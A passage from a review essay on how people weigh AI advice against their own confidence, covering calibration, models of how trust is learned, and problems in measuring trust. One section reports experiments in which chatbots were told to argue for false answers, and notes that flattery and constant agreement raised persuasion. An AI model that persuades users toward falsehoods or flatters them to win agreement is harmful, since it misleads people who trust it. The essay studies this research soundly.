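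These ranks are high, but they don't measure how much accuracy people lost. The best policy either always switches or never switches in each case. A random policy is a set of 12 switching probabilities between 0 and 1, so it will almost never be close to the best choice in every case. A policy can therefore beat 90% of random policies and still fall well short of the best.

Participants had advantages over people predicting share prices. Most people are good at recognising everyday objects and can tell when they can't make one out. The aid also showed its confidence in each answer, and feedback let people learn how good its advice was. But the same images were often difficult for both people and the aid. Participants' confidence before seeing the advice had a correlation of 0.28 with version A's stated confidence and 0.47 with version C's. This overlap limits how much people can gain by switching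 to the aid's answer, because advice is most useful when the person's confidence is low and the aid's is high.

### What changes self-confidence?

Self-confidence is a useful guide to switching only if it rises and falls with accuracy, but it can also be affected by other things, such as the tone of a text. Takayanagi and colleagues wrote each earnings summary in a positive, a neutral and a negative tone without changing the facts. Participants were more confident after reading the positive and negative versions than after the neutral one.

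An aid's mistakes can also lower people's confidence in themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which participants' self-confidence rose after positive feedback and fell after negative feedback. When the AI became less accurate, the person and the AI together made more errors, the feedback became more negative and participants lost confidence in themselves. Chong and colleagues also found that people accepted AI suggestions more readily when their self-confidence was low. These findings suggest that a bad aid may make people doubt themselves and so become more willing to follow it.

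Li, Yang and their co-authors tested whether an aid's stated confidence also affects the user's own confidence. They asked 270 people to predict incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI that showed its confidence, then 40 alone again. Depending on the group, the AI gave advice, worked as an equal partner or made the decision while the person supervised. Three of the six groups were told immediately whether answers were right.

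Participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed closer to it after they stopped working with the AI. Feedback weakened the effect. A moderator who is right 70% of the time but starts reporting 80% confidence, as the classifier does, becomes overconfident without becoming less accurate. Comparing the moderator's confidence with the classifier's is then less useful for deciding whose answer to prefer. The log-odds sum assumes that a person forms an opinion independently of the aid, but this experiment suggests that their confidence in that opinion may depend on the aid, even in cases where it gives no advice.

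### Asking a chatbot for advice

With a chatbot, people also choose whether to ask for advice and how much of it to use. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) studied both choices by having people plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the advice as a plan for each event, and the researchers secretly removed an important step from it. Everyone who received advice on an event saw essentially the same plan.

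In the first study, 200 people each planned four events and could ask for advice on any of them, which they did 81% of the time. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about 5, while the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about 5. The two effects were almost equal and opposite, as the "confidence vs. trust" hypothesis predicts. There was no sign that the effect of one kind of confidence depended on the level of the other, unlike in Williams and colleagues' penguin game, where trust appeared to matter only to confident players.

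Confidence had much less effect on how people used the advice once they had it. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by the similarity between the participant's plan and the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered similarity by only 0.03, and the same increase in confidence in the AI raised it by 0.02. More than half of the plans written with advice had a similarity above 0.8, which suggests that many people used most of the advice, however confident they were.

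The missing step appeared in 30% of the plans written without advice and 15% of those written with it. The people who declined advice may have been better planners, so the researchers assigned advice at random in a second study. Of the 300 participants, 146 received advice on the second and third of four events, and the rest received none. This time the researchers removed three steps from each AI plan. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people without it. The plans written with advice were still more complete overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer compared with 44%. The advice therefore helped on average, but it made people less likely to think of the steps it left out. More self-confident participants included more of the missing steps, whereas confidence in the AI made no difference.

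Receiving advice raised people's confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but their figures show this only for participants who started with below-average self-confidence. Those who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.11 of a standard deviation, and those who started one standard deviation above average lost about as much. Advice had no effect on the self-confidence of participants who started at the average.

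The advice did not affect later self-confidence either. By the fourth event, which everybody planned without help, self-confidence had fallen slightly and by the same amount in both groups. Confidence in the AI did not change significantly in either group. Li, Yang and their co-authors did find a lasting effect, but their participants had seen 40 numerical confidence ratings, while the participants in this study had read two plans with no such ratings.

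### Does correcting self-confidence help?

If people's confidence doesn't match their accuracy, teaching them to judge their own accuracy might help them use advice. According to Cau and Spano, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried three methods: prompting people to think, having them bet on their answers and giving them real-time feedback. All three improved calibration, and feedback also made people more accurate when they worked with an aid. But better calibration was not enough to produce appropriate reliance.

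Cau and Spano ran two further studies using income predictions. In the first, 128 people judged 20 profiles without an aid. After each one, they learned whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident. People counted as well calibrated if their average confidence was within five percentage points of their accuracy. Of the 128, 116 were overconfident, 11 well calibrated and one underconfident.

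Five points is a strict limit for 20 questions, because each answer is worth five points. Someone who was always 60% sure, and had a 60% chance of being right on each question, would fall outside the limit about half the time by luck alone. But luck would make as many people look underconfident as overconfident, so it can't explain a split of 116 to 1.

In the second study, 159 people went through the same training and also saw a summary of their calibration. Each person then judged 20 more profiles as part of one of three groups. The first group had no aid. The second group answered first, then saw the AI's prediction and confidence and could revise their answers. The third group had an aid that the researchers adapted to each person's calibration and accuracy, for instance by showing confident predictions to overconfident people before they answered.

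In the group without an aid, the training made no visible difference. Accuracy went from 62% during training to 60% afterwards, and the number of overconfident people rose from 42 to 44 out of 53. Every group received the training, so the study can't show how people would have done without it. Accuracy rose to 70% in the group that could revise their answers and to 67% in the group with the adapted aid. Adapting the aid brought no clear benefit, since the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

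The group that revised their answers also became better calibrated, and the number of overconfident people fell from 49 to 25. This was probably because they copied the AI, whose stated confidence was well calibrated, so anyone who adopted it would look well calibrated too. Among the 49 who had been overconfident during training, 88% of final answers matched the AI's. They were wrong on 11% of the profiles that the AI got right and 86% of those it got wrong. The AI was right on 75% of the profiles by design, so they would have done better by copying it every time.

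Calibration training might not help much, even when it works. Suppose the moderator learns that they are overconfident and lowers every rating by 10 points. Their average confidence is now closer to their accuracy, which may help them decide when the classifier is more reliable than they are. But the order of their ratings is unchanged, so they are no better at telling which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

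### Belief and self-confidence in the same experiment

The 240 participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* did ten trials of each of three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. On each trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was right on 30% of grammar trials, 60% of travel trials and 90% of picture trials. After each trial, participants saw the correct answer, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

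Both ratings predicted whether people delegated on the next choice. With both in the same model, a rise from 0 to 100 in belief about the AI added 1.92 to the log-odds of delegating, and the same rise in self-confidence subtracted 1.54. For someone with an even chance of delegating, a 10-point rise in belief would increase that chance to 55%, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence would reduce it to 46%. If both rose by 10 points, the effects would almost cancel out.

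The evidence for the paper's claim that belief is the main driver of delegation is weak, because the gap between the two coefficients, 0.38, is only slightly larger than the standard error of either one. Participants' self-confidence before the first trial of a task did not predict their choice on that trial.

The two ratings affected delegation much less than they would have if people had simply followed the higher one. Suppose one person gives the AI a 90% chance of being right and themselves 50%, and another gives the reverse. To get the most answers right, the first should always delegate and the second never should. According to the model, the first person's odds of delegating are only about four times the second's. For example, the first might delegate on 67% of trials and the second on 33%.

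Participants gave these ratings for the task in general, before choosing whether to delegate the next question. The experiment can therefore show that people who feel competent at grammar delegate less, but not whether they keep the sentences they are sure about and delegate the rest. By the arithmetic of switching, delegating selectively in this way is more valuable than delegating according to general confidence.

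The experiment also bears on Adams's view that trust is more than a set of beliefs about accuracy. The researchers took the model based on beliefs about the AI and added people's general tendency to trust automation. More trusting people delegated more, even with those beliefs held constant. This gives Adams some support, but a general tendency differs from trust in this particular AI, and it might partly reflect low self-confidence, which that version of the model left out. Participants also rated their trust in the AI after every trial, so adding those ratings to the model with both belief and self-confidence would be a more direct test.

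## How do people learn how far to believe an aid?

A new user doesn't yet know how well an aid's stated confidence has matched its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust*, ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers model how people learn from experience how far to rely on that confidence.

They assume that people translate the aid's stated confidence into a belief of their own, and that on the log-odds scale the translation is a straight line:

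log-odds(perceived accuracy) = b + w × log-odds(stated confidence)

Perceived accuracy is the person's belief that a particular answer is right. The intercept b, which Li and Steyvers call baseline trust, is the person's log-odds for an answer marked at 50%, since 50% has log-odds of 0. The slope w is sensitivity to confidence. Someone who takes the stated confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Someone who ignores it has w = 0, and someone who thinks confident answers are less likely to be right than doubtful ones has a negative w.

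Li and Steyvers estimate that the average person starts with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Such a person reads a stated confidence of 10% as about 29%, and 50% as about 65%. For 90%, which has log-odds of 2.20, the sum is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or about 89%. So the average newcomer reads a stated confidence below about 87% as higher than stated, and one above that as lower.

After each answer, the person finds out whether the aid was right (1) or wrong (0). The prediction error is this outcome minus the perceived accuracy, and it changes both numbers:

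new b = b + rate × error

new w = w + rate × error × log-odds(stated confidence)

The model gives b and w two learning rates each, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Suppose the aid reports 90% confidence in an answer that turns out to be wrong. The person had read that 90% as 89%, so the error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. For people with an overconfident aid, Li and Steyvers estimated rates after a wrong answer of 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. With these rates, b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59, so the person now reads 90% as 82% and 50% as 55%. If the answer had been right, the error would have been 0.11, and the person would now read 90% as 92%.

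This model takes into account how confident the aid was, unlike a model that only counts successes and failures. A mistake made at 10% confidence lowers b only a little and raises w, because the aid's low confidence was justified.

### Fifty trials with a misleading number

Li and Steyvers tested the model on 200 online participants. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. The aid then gave its answer on which colour had more dots, along with its confidence. Participants judged whether the aid was correct and immediately found out whether they were right.

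The aid was right half the time in all four groups, but the confidence it showed when right and when wrong differed between them. In the standard group, it typically showed about 73% confidence when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. The overconfident aid typically showed about 88% when right and 50% when wrong, and the underconfident aid about 50% and 12%. In the last group, the standard pattern was reversed, with the aid typically showing 27% when right and 73% when wrong.

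| Aid | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 among people with the overconfident aid and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 among those with the underconfident aid. With the average starting values, a person thinks the aid is more likely right than wrong whenever it shows more than about 30% confidence. By the end, people with the overconfident aid required about 66%, fairly close to the best cut-off of about 73%.

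Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. These "non-learners" ended with a slope near zero, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one.

The task was easier than learning how far to trust most real aids. The confidence ratings for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, and an ideal observer could have scored 97%. Even the standard aid was badly calibrated in the usual sense, since nearly every answer it marked at 70% was right. Participants therefore had to find a cut-off rather than learn what 70% means. With a well-calibrated aid, three in ten answers marked at 70% would be wrong, so each outcome would be less informative and learning should take longer.

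The model matched 75% of participants' choices, compared with 50% for guessing, but Li and Steyvers fitted it to those same choices and did not compare it with another learning rule. Some of its estimates are also hard to take literally. Starting slopes had an average of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.8. If they follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about a third of people began by thinking that higher confidence meant a worse answer. Fifty yes/no judgements are probably too few to estimate each person's starting slope.

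The learning rates raise a similar doubt. Baseline trust changed more after wrong answers with the overconfident aid, and more after right answers with the underconfident one. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the most informative outcomes. But participants don't know on the first trial which kind of aid they have. The rates may simply be the values that make the equation match the change in people's trust from start to finish. If so, they would not predict how someone will learn about a new aid.

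Participants also had no useful evidence of their own, because the two colours had equal numbers of dots. This design isolates how people learn about the aid, but it removes the role of self-confidence.

### When people have an opinion of their own

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two judge-advisor experiments in which a total of 252 people identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The aid was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Without the aid, people were right about 65% of the time.

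In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without feedback. Only 29% of those with the underconfident aid and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified it correctly, and most thought its confidence was about right. Over the next 30 photographs, a well-calibrated aid raised people's accuracy by 12 percentage points, an overconfident one by 7 and an underconfident one by 6.5.

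In the second experiment, participants were told in advance what kind of aid they had and received feedback during practice. About three quarters now described the aid correctly, but participants improved no more than those in the first experiment, gaining 8 points with the overconfident aid and 7 with the underconfident one. They also rated the aid's accuracy as less trustworthy than the first group had, although it was just as accurate.

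This is the wrong lesson to draw about the underconfident aid. Someone who learns that an aid is more accurate than its stated confidence should raise b, as people did in *Learning to Trust*. Li and colleagues suggest that people may judge machines as they judge one another, and take a lack of confidence as a sign of poor skill. The feedback was also too brief to correct this impression, because an aid with 60% stated confidence and 70% accuracy gets only one more answer in ten right than its confidence implies. Most of what participants knew about its calibration must therefore have come from the announcement.

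In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues varied calibration from one answer to the next. They gave 184 people 20 difficult five-option logic puzzles. After a first attempt at each puzzle, participants saw a simulated aid's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The aid was right on ten puzzles. The researchers called the label calibrated when a right answer had high confidence or a wrong one had low confidence (eight puzzles), and miscalibrated when a right answer had low confidence or a wrong one had high confidence (seven puzzles). The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

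Anyone who follows confident advice and ignores doubtful advice would produce this pattern. They gain when confident advice is right, lose when it is wrong, and miss out when doubtful advice is right. The study therefore shows that people took the labels seriously, but not whether they could learn to disregard them. High and low labels correctly indicated whether the advice was right on only 8 of 15 puzzles, so someone who knew the results would have learned to ignore the labels, but the paper describes no feedback on the answers. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the gap.

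### Slow recovery after confident mistakes

Feedback can also leave people too cautious. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether a simulated aid had answered each of 60 questions correctly and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers. In one group, the aid gave five confident wrong answers in a row after the first ten questions, then returned to normal.

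Those five mistakes had a lasting effect. People in this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group whose aid behaved normally throughout. After the mistakes, the affected group earned about 4.0 cents a question and the other group 5.2. Five correct answers that the aid gave with low confidence lowered bets less. When the confident mistakes were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people also bet less on the other subject.

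Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust in the aid, but participants were betting on their own judgement of whether the aid was right or wrong, so a low bet may show that they doubted their ability to judge it. In the last 20 rounds, people who had seen five confident mistakes judged the aid almost as accurately as those who had seen none (90% against 92%), but bet 5.3 cents rather than 6.8. Their beliefs about the aid seem to have recovered better than their willingness to act on them, and Li and Steyvers's equation describes only the beliefs.

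### Chatbots that argue for the wrong answer

A chatbot gives reasons for its answer, and the user may never find out whether the answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people learn about such an aid. Participants first answered 30 tricky questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

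The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always defended the right answer, a mixed one did so twice and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants then adopted the adviser's answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
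| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The last conversation was about a question that participants had been unsure of. When participants got feedback after each conversation, the adviser's record made a large difference to how often it persuaded them. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times persuaded people as often as one that had always been right.

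The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. This time the last conversation concerned the correct answer that each participant was most sure of, and the adviser always argued for the wrong one. The 67% in the table therefore shows how often a good record led people to give up a right answer. (Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant.)

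Switching may have been reasonable. By design, two of the four answers that participants had already discussed were wrong, although they had been very sure of them. Those who received feedback had therefore learned both that their own confidence was a poor guide and that the helpful adviser had been right every time. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two lessons.

Following the unhelpful adviser is harder to justify. When there are two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer. Yet 61% of participants in the first experiment adopted the unhelpful adviser's answer when unsure of their own. Participants with reversed confidence numbers faced much the same problem, and many failed to solve it in 50 trials, while the students in the first experiment had only four conversations.

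Their reliance also didn't match what they said about the adviser. They rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, students without feedback thought the unhelpful adviser had been wrong more often than the helpful one, but followed both equally. People also couldn't tell why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they considered honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead almost equally likely. If people can't distinguish error from deliberate deception, a model may not need to treat the two differently until people are told which occurred.

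### Why was nothing learned without feedback?

People can sometimes learn how good an adviser is without being told who was right. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) propose that people do this by comparing the advice with their own answers, giving the most weight to the answers they are most sure of.

The moderator and the classifier, for instance, agree on 62% of reviews if their errors are independent. A moderator who used this agreement rate to estimate the classifier's accuracy would guess too low, but would still rank the classifier above a less accurate one. If the moderator counts only the reviews on which they are 90% sure, and right 90% of the time, the agreement rate rises to 74%, which is closer to the classifier's actual accuracy.

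In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers over 500 trials. Accurate advisers influenced them more than inaccurate ones did, with no significant difference between people who received feedback and those who did not.

Their second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. Some advisers tended to make the same mistakes as the participant, so they agreed often without being especially accurate. Participants without feedback rated the advisers who agreed more often as more competent, and the ratings did not reflect accuracy at all. Accuracy still had a small effect on how far the advice moved them. Advisers who agreed more often had an advantage even when participants received feedback.

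Jones and colleagues point out that their own design may have blocked this kind of learning. Participants were very sure of their answers in the first four conversations, and every adviser agreed with exactly two of them, so participants could not use agreement to tell helpful advisers from unhelpful ones. The result shows that people did not learn from the arguments alone, but users of a real chatbot may also be able to learn from how often it agrees with them. If they judge it that way, a chatbot that agrees with everything they say would gain their trust regardless of the quality of its advice.

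### Arguments, truth and flattery

In the third experiment, conversations with the chatbot persuaded people 42% of the time overall, compared with 17% for a bare hint naming an answer. The adviser's record had a similar effect on how persuasive each was. Jones and colleagues think this may mean that people learned how good a cue the adviser's answer was, without forming any special bond with the chatbot through conversation.

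The fourth experiment used adults recruited online, with GPT-5 as the chatbot and other participants as the human advisers. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser agreed from the start, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A helpful record made the chatbot more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. The human advisers were not experts, and half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. Their bad explanations may have undone the credibility they gained by being right.

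Participants also followed the chatbot often from the start. When it disagreed with them in their first conversation, before it had a track record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. After four helpful conversations they did so 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. Li and Steyvers's participants likewise began with positive baseline trust.

If people could recognise bad arguments, they would have some protection even without feedback. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not explain its success, and found that chatbots persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one. The gap was only about 1 percentage point when people had been 50% sure of their own answer, but about 17 points when they had been 90% sure. People who were right and confident could resist a false argument,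 but people who were unsure could not tell it from a true one. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so being unsure is probably the more common case.

Part of the advantage may come from chatbots conceding, which they did in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. Without those concessions, the overall advantage narrowly missed statistical significance, although it still grew with people's confidence.

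When the chatbot and the participant disagreed, the odds of persuasion were 1.55 times as high if the chatbot flattered the participant, enough to raise a 70% chance to 78%. If the flattery came in its first message, the odds were 2.5 times as high, even after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. But flattery was not assigned at random, and chatbots may flatter people who already seem ready to agree. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, so flattery was not essential.

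### What would the learning model need?

To describe such conversations, Li and Steyvers's model would first need to include the person's own opinion, and summing log-odds is a simple way to add it. In the earlier example, the moderator was 70% sure the review was genuine, and the classifier marked it "fake, 80%". With the average starting values, the moderator reads the classifier's 80% as 83%. The log-odds then sum to 0.85 − 1.56 = −0.71, which means a 33% chance that the review is genuine.

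The update also needs an outcome. Without feedback, the moderator could use their own belief instead, as Pescetelli and Yeung suggest. Before seeing the verdict, the moderator thought there was a 30% chance that the review was fake. Judged by that belief, the prediction error is 0.30 − 0.83 = −0.53, and trust in the classifier falls. But if the moderator uses their belief after the advice, a 67% chance of fake, the error shrinks to −0.16. If the aid persuaded the moderator all the way to 83%, there would be no error. A persuasive aid could therefore be wrong repeatedly without losing trust, because persuading the user removes the error that would lower it.

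This can't fully explain what Jones and colleagues found. In the early conversations of their third experiment, participants without feedback rejected about half of the chatbot's false claims. They should have trusted it less afterwards, but they relied on it just as much in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. In the model, the learning rate would then be much lower when nobody confirms the error. Researchers could estimate that rate by giving people feedback that is sometimes wrong.

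The model would also need a term for the argument. In the third experiment, with feedback, replacing the hint with a conversation raised the log-odds of adopting the adviser's answer by 1.8 if the adviser was helpful and by 1.4 if it was unhelpful. A helpful record, compared with an unhelpful one, raised the log-odds by 2.0 in conversation and by 1.7 with hints. Each effect was similar in both cases, so a model that adds an effect of the record to an effect of the argument would fit fairly well. It would not fit the fourth experiment, where a good record helped chatbots but not people. The argument's effect would also have to depend on whether the claim was true and how much the person already knew.

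Finally, the chatbots argued in words instead of giving percentages, so a modeller would have to infer their expressed confidence from what they wrote. Five conversations per person are too few to estimate all this. An experiment would need many more, and participants would have to report before and after each one how likely they thought the chatbot was to be right.

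## Why has no single model covered belief, confidence and trust together?

Each model described so far leaves something out. Gao and Lee's model includes beliefs, trust and self-confidence, but only for whole tasks, and it treats trust as a delayed copy of a belief. Tejeda and colleagues' model covers single answers but has no term for trust. Li and Steyvers's model describes how people learn to read an aid's stated confidence, but the people in it have no opinion of their own. The models are difficult to combine because each added term requires data that can distinguish it from the others, and such data are hard to get.

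### Measures of trust disagree

Researchers can ask people how much they trust an aid, watch whether they follow it, or record signals such as heart rate and eye movements. If these measured the same thing, they would rise and fall together. Patton collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they relied on automation. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also call the average correlation "quite low". In experiments that varied an aid's reliability, they found higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

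The extreme values come from very small samples, 0.71 from six people and −0.23 from 18 operators of Lee and Moray's juice plant. But larger samples also gave weak correlations, such as four between −0.22 and 0.20 in a group of 98.

These correlations compare different people, so they can hide a strong effect within each person. Suppose one moderator rates their trust at 8 on a good day and 6 on a bad day, and switches to the classifier's answer in 50% and 30% of disagreements, respectively. Another rates theirs at 5 and 3, and switches in 70% and 50%. Each moderator switches 20 percentage points more often when their trust is two points higher, yet the moderator with the higher ratings switches less often than the other. Patton also cites several studies in which trust helped explain why people relied more on more reliable automation.

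Leaving out self-confidence doesn't easily explain the low correlation between trust and reliance. If reliance depended entirely on trust minus self-confidence, and the two varied equally and independently, trust alone would still correlate with reliance at about 0.71.

Where people look may indicate their trust better than what they choose. People who trusted automation more checked it less (average correlation −0.31), but this average comes from two studies, the larger with 35 people.

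Beliefs can also change with little change in behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which giving users information about an expert system helped them judge its reliability but barely affected their willingness to take its advice.

The best reply is that the measures disagree because they capture different things. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review by Kohn and colleagues, sorts them using Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, in which only one of six components is trust itself. The others lead to trust, provide its context or follow from it. A question about an aid's competence measures how trustworthy the aid seems, and a question about machines in general measures a person's propensity to trust. Following the aid's advice is a result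 of trust. Kohn and colleagues want researchers to say which component each measure captures. A model could then try to explain a weak correlation between ratings and reliance.

This works less well for the parts of trust that don't concern performance. Muir proposed in 1994 that trust in a machine combines the expectations that the natural and moral order will persist, that the machine will perform competently, and that it will meet its responsibilities to the user. If each expectation can strengthen or weaken the others' effects, the equation for trust needs eight coefficients. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the components of this and similar models are neither clearly defined nor measurable. Modellers have therefore had an equation that covers more than performance for over thirty years, but little data to use in it.

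Some researchers would rather measure only behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Even these experiments were based on three different views of what appropriate reliance is. Nearly all of them also used subjective measures, and 20 of the 22 tested novices.

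### Different inner states lead to the same choice

Behavioural data also pose what statisticians call an identification problem, because several sets of values for a model's hidden quantities can fit the same choices equally well. For example, the same choices can be explained by people overweighting their own evidence or underweighting the aid's. In Gao and Lee's model, choices depend on the difference between trust and self-confidence. Raising both by the same amount leaves every choice unchanged, so choices alone cannot show how high either one is.

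Agreement with the aid is especially hard to interpret. Suppose two moderators each give the same final answer as the classifier on 80 of 100 reviews. The first, who is right 70% of the time alone, agreed with the classifier on 62 reviews from the start and switched to its answer on 18 more. The second, who is right 95% of the time alone, agreed on 77 from the start and switched on only three. A researcher who saw only the final answers would conclude that both moderators relied on the classifier equally.

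Recording a first answer solves this, and 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies used a design with several steps. But asking for a first answer may change how people use advice. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI’s Nudge*, cite experiments in which it seemed to reduce over-reliance, possibly at the cost of more under-reliance. (Tejeda and colleagues found no evidence that the timing mattered in their task.)

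The alternative is to infer the first answer, but this is imprecise. Li and colleagues had 53 people judge without help whether patients had diabetes, and used their answers to predict what an average person would decide alone. The predictions were right 67% of the time. If a third of a model's predictions of unaided opinions are wrong, it will attribute some answers to advice that people already agreed with, and miss some cases where advice changed their answer.

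### Trust changes at several speeds

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a model should represent situational trust over minutes, learned trust over days and dispositional trust over years, and should use data that cover the same timescales. They criticise a 2020 model by Monir Rabby and colleagues for including the strength of a person's prior beliefs, which form slowly, when its data came from trials only seconds or minutes apart.

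A 2017 model by Akash and colleagues shows how one equation can combine several speeds:

change in trust = a × (experience − trust) + b × (cumulative trust − trust) + c × (expectation − trust)

Experience is what just happened. Cumulative trust is an average of past trust that gives the most weight to recent levels. Expectation is formed before the session and stays fixed throughout. Trust moves towards each of the three, with a strength set by a, b or c.

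Suppose a is 0.2, c is 0.1, the person's expectation is 0.5 and the aid works perfectly, so experience is always 1. Trust rises until the pull of experience balances the pull of expectation, at 0.83. (Cumulative trust equals trust by then, so it has no further effect.) The person never trusts the aid completely, however long it keeps working. In Guo and Yang's model, by contrast, the starting counts matter less with every trial.

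The evidence favours fading, since the effect of a person's general propensity to trust weakens as they gain experience with a particular system, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. But a short experiment may not distinguish an expectation that never fades from one that fades slowly. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest using surveys for the slow processes, behaviour over whole sessions for learned trust, and workload and moment-to-moment decisions for the fast ones. Researchers would have to take these measures from the same people over weeks or months.

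### People differ

Research cited in *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) has linked reliance on AI to demographics and personality, so a model of the average user may not describe any actual user. Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this problem but requires each person to make many decisions.

Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024) try a compromise in *Mix and Match*. Their model treats each decision as a mixture of a few types of decision-maker, all of whom follow the same steps. The person forms an opinion from the details of the case, then averages their own confidence in the aid's answer with the aid's stated confidence. They work out the value of accepting and of rejecting the advice, and usually choose the option with the higher value.

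Two numbers govern the last steps. The perceived penalty is how bad a wrong answer seems, and the sensitivity is how consistently the person picks the better option. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs the penalty. If C is the averaged confidence, then

log-odds of accepting = sensitivity × (1 + penalty) × (2C − 1)

In the running example, the moderator is 70% sure that a review is genuine and the classifier marks it "fake, 80%". The moderator's confidence in "fake" is 30%, so C is 55%. Adding log-odds would give 63%. Lu and colleagues found two types among people who predicted incomes. The less common type would accept the classifier's answer here 57% of the time, and the more common type 70%.

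They fitted the model to data from three tasks and chose the number of types with a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The last column of the table is the product in the formula.

| Task | Share of decision-makers | Penalty | Sensitivity | Sensitivity × (1 + penalty) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan risk | 29% | 0.44 | 3.24 | 4.7 |
| Loan risk | 38% | 0.52 | 4.73 | 7.2 |
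| Loan risk | 33% | 0.66 | 7.25 | 12.0 |
| Diabetes | 26% | 0.81 | 2.41 | 4.4 |
| Diabetes | 74% | 0.92 | 4.72 | 9.1 |
| Income | 13% | 0.61 | 1.83 | 2.9 |
| Income | 87% | 0.93 | 4.40 | 8.5 |

Lu and colleagues point out that types with a higher penalty also have a higher sensitivity, and suggest that people who fear mistakes think more carefully. The pattern could also come from the formula, in which only the product of penalty and sensitivity affects people's choices. A penalty of 0.2 with a sensitivity of 2.46 would therefore fit the rarer income type exactly as well as the published values. If fitting one type requires a larger product, the fitting method can raise both numbers, which will then appear related.

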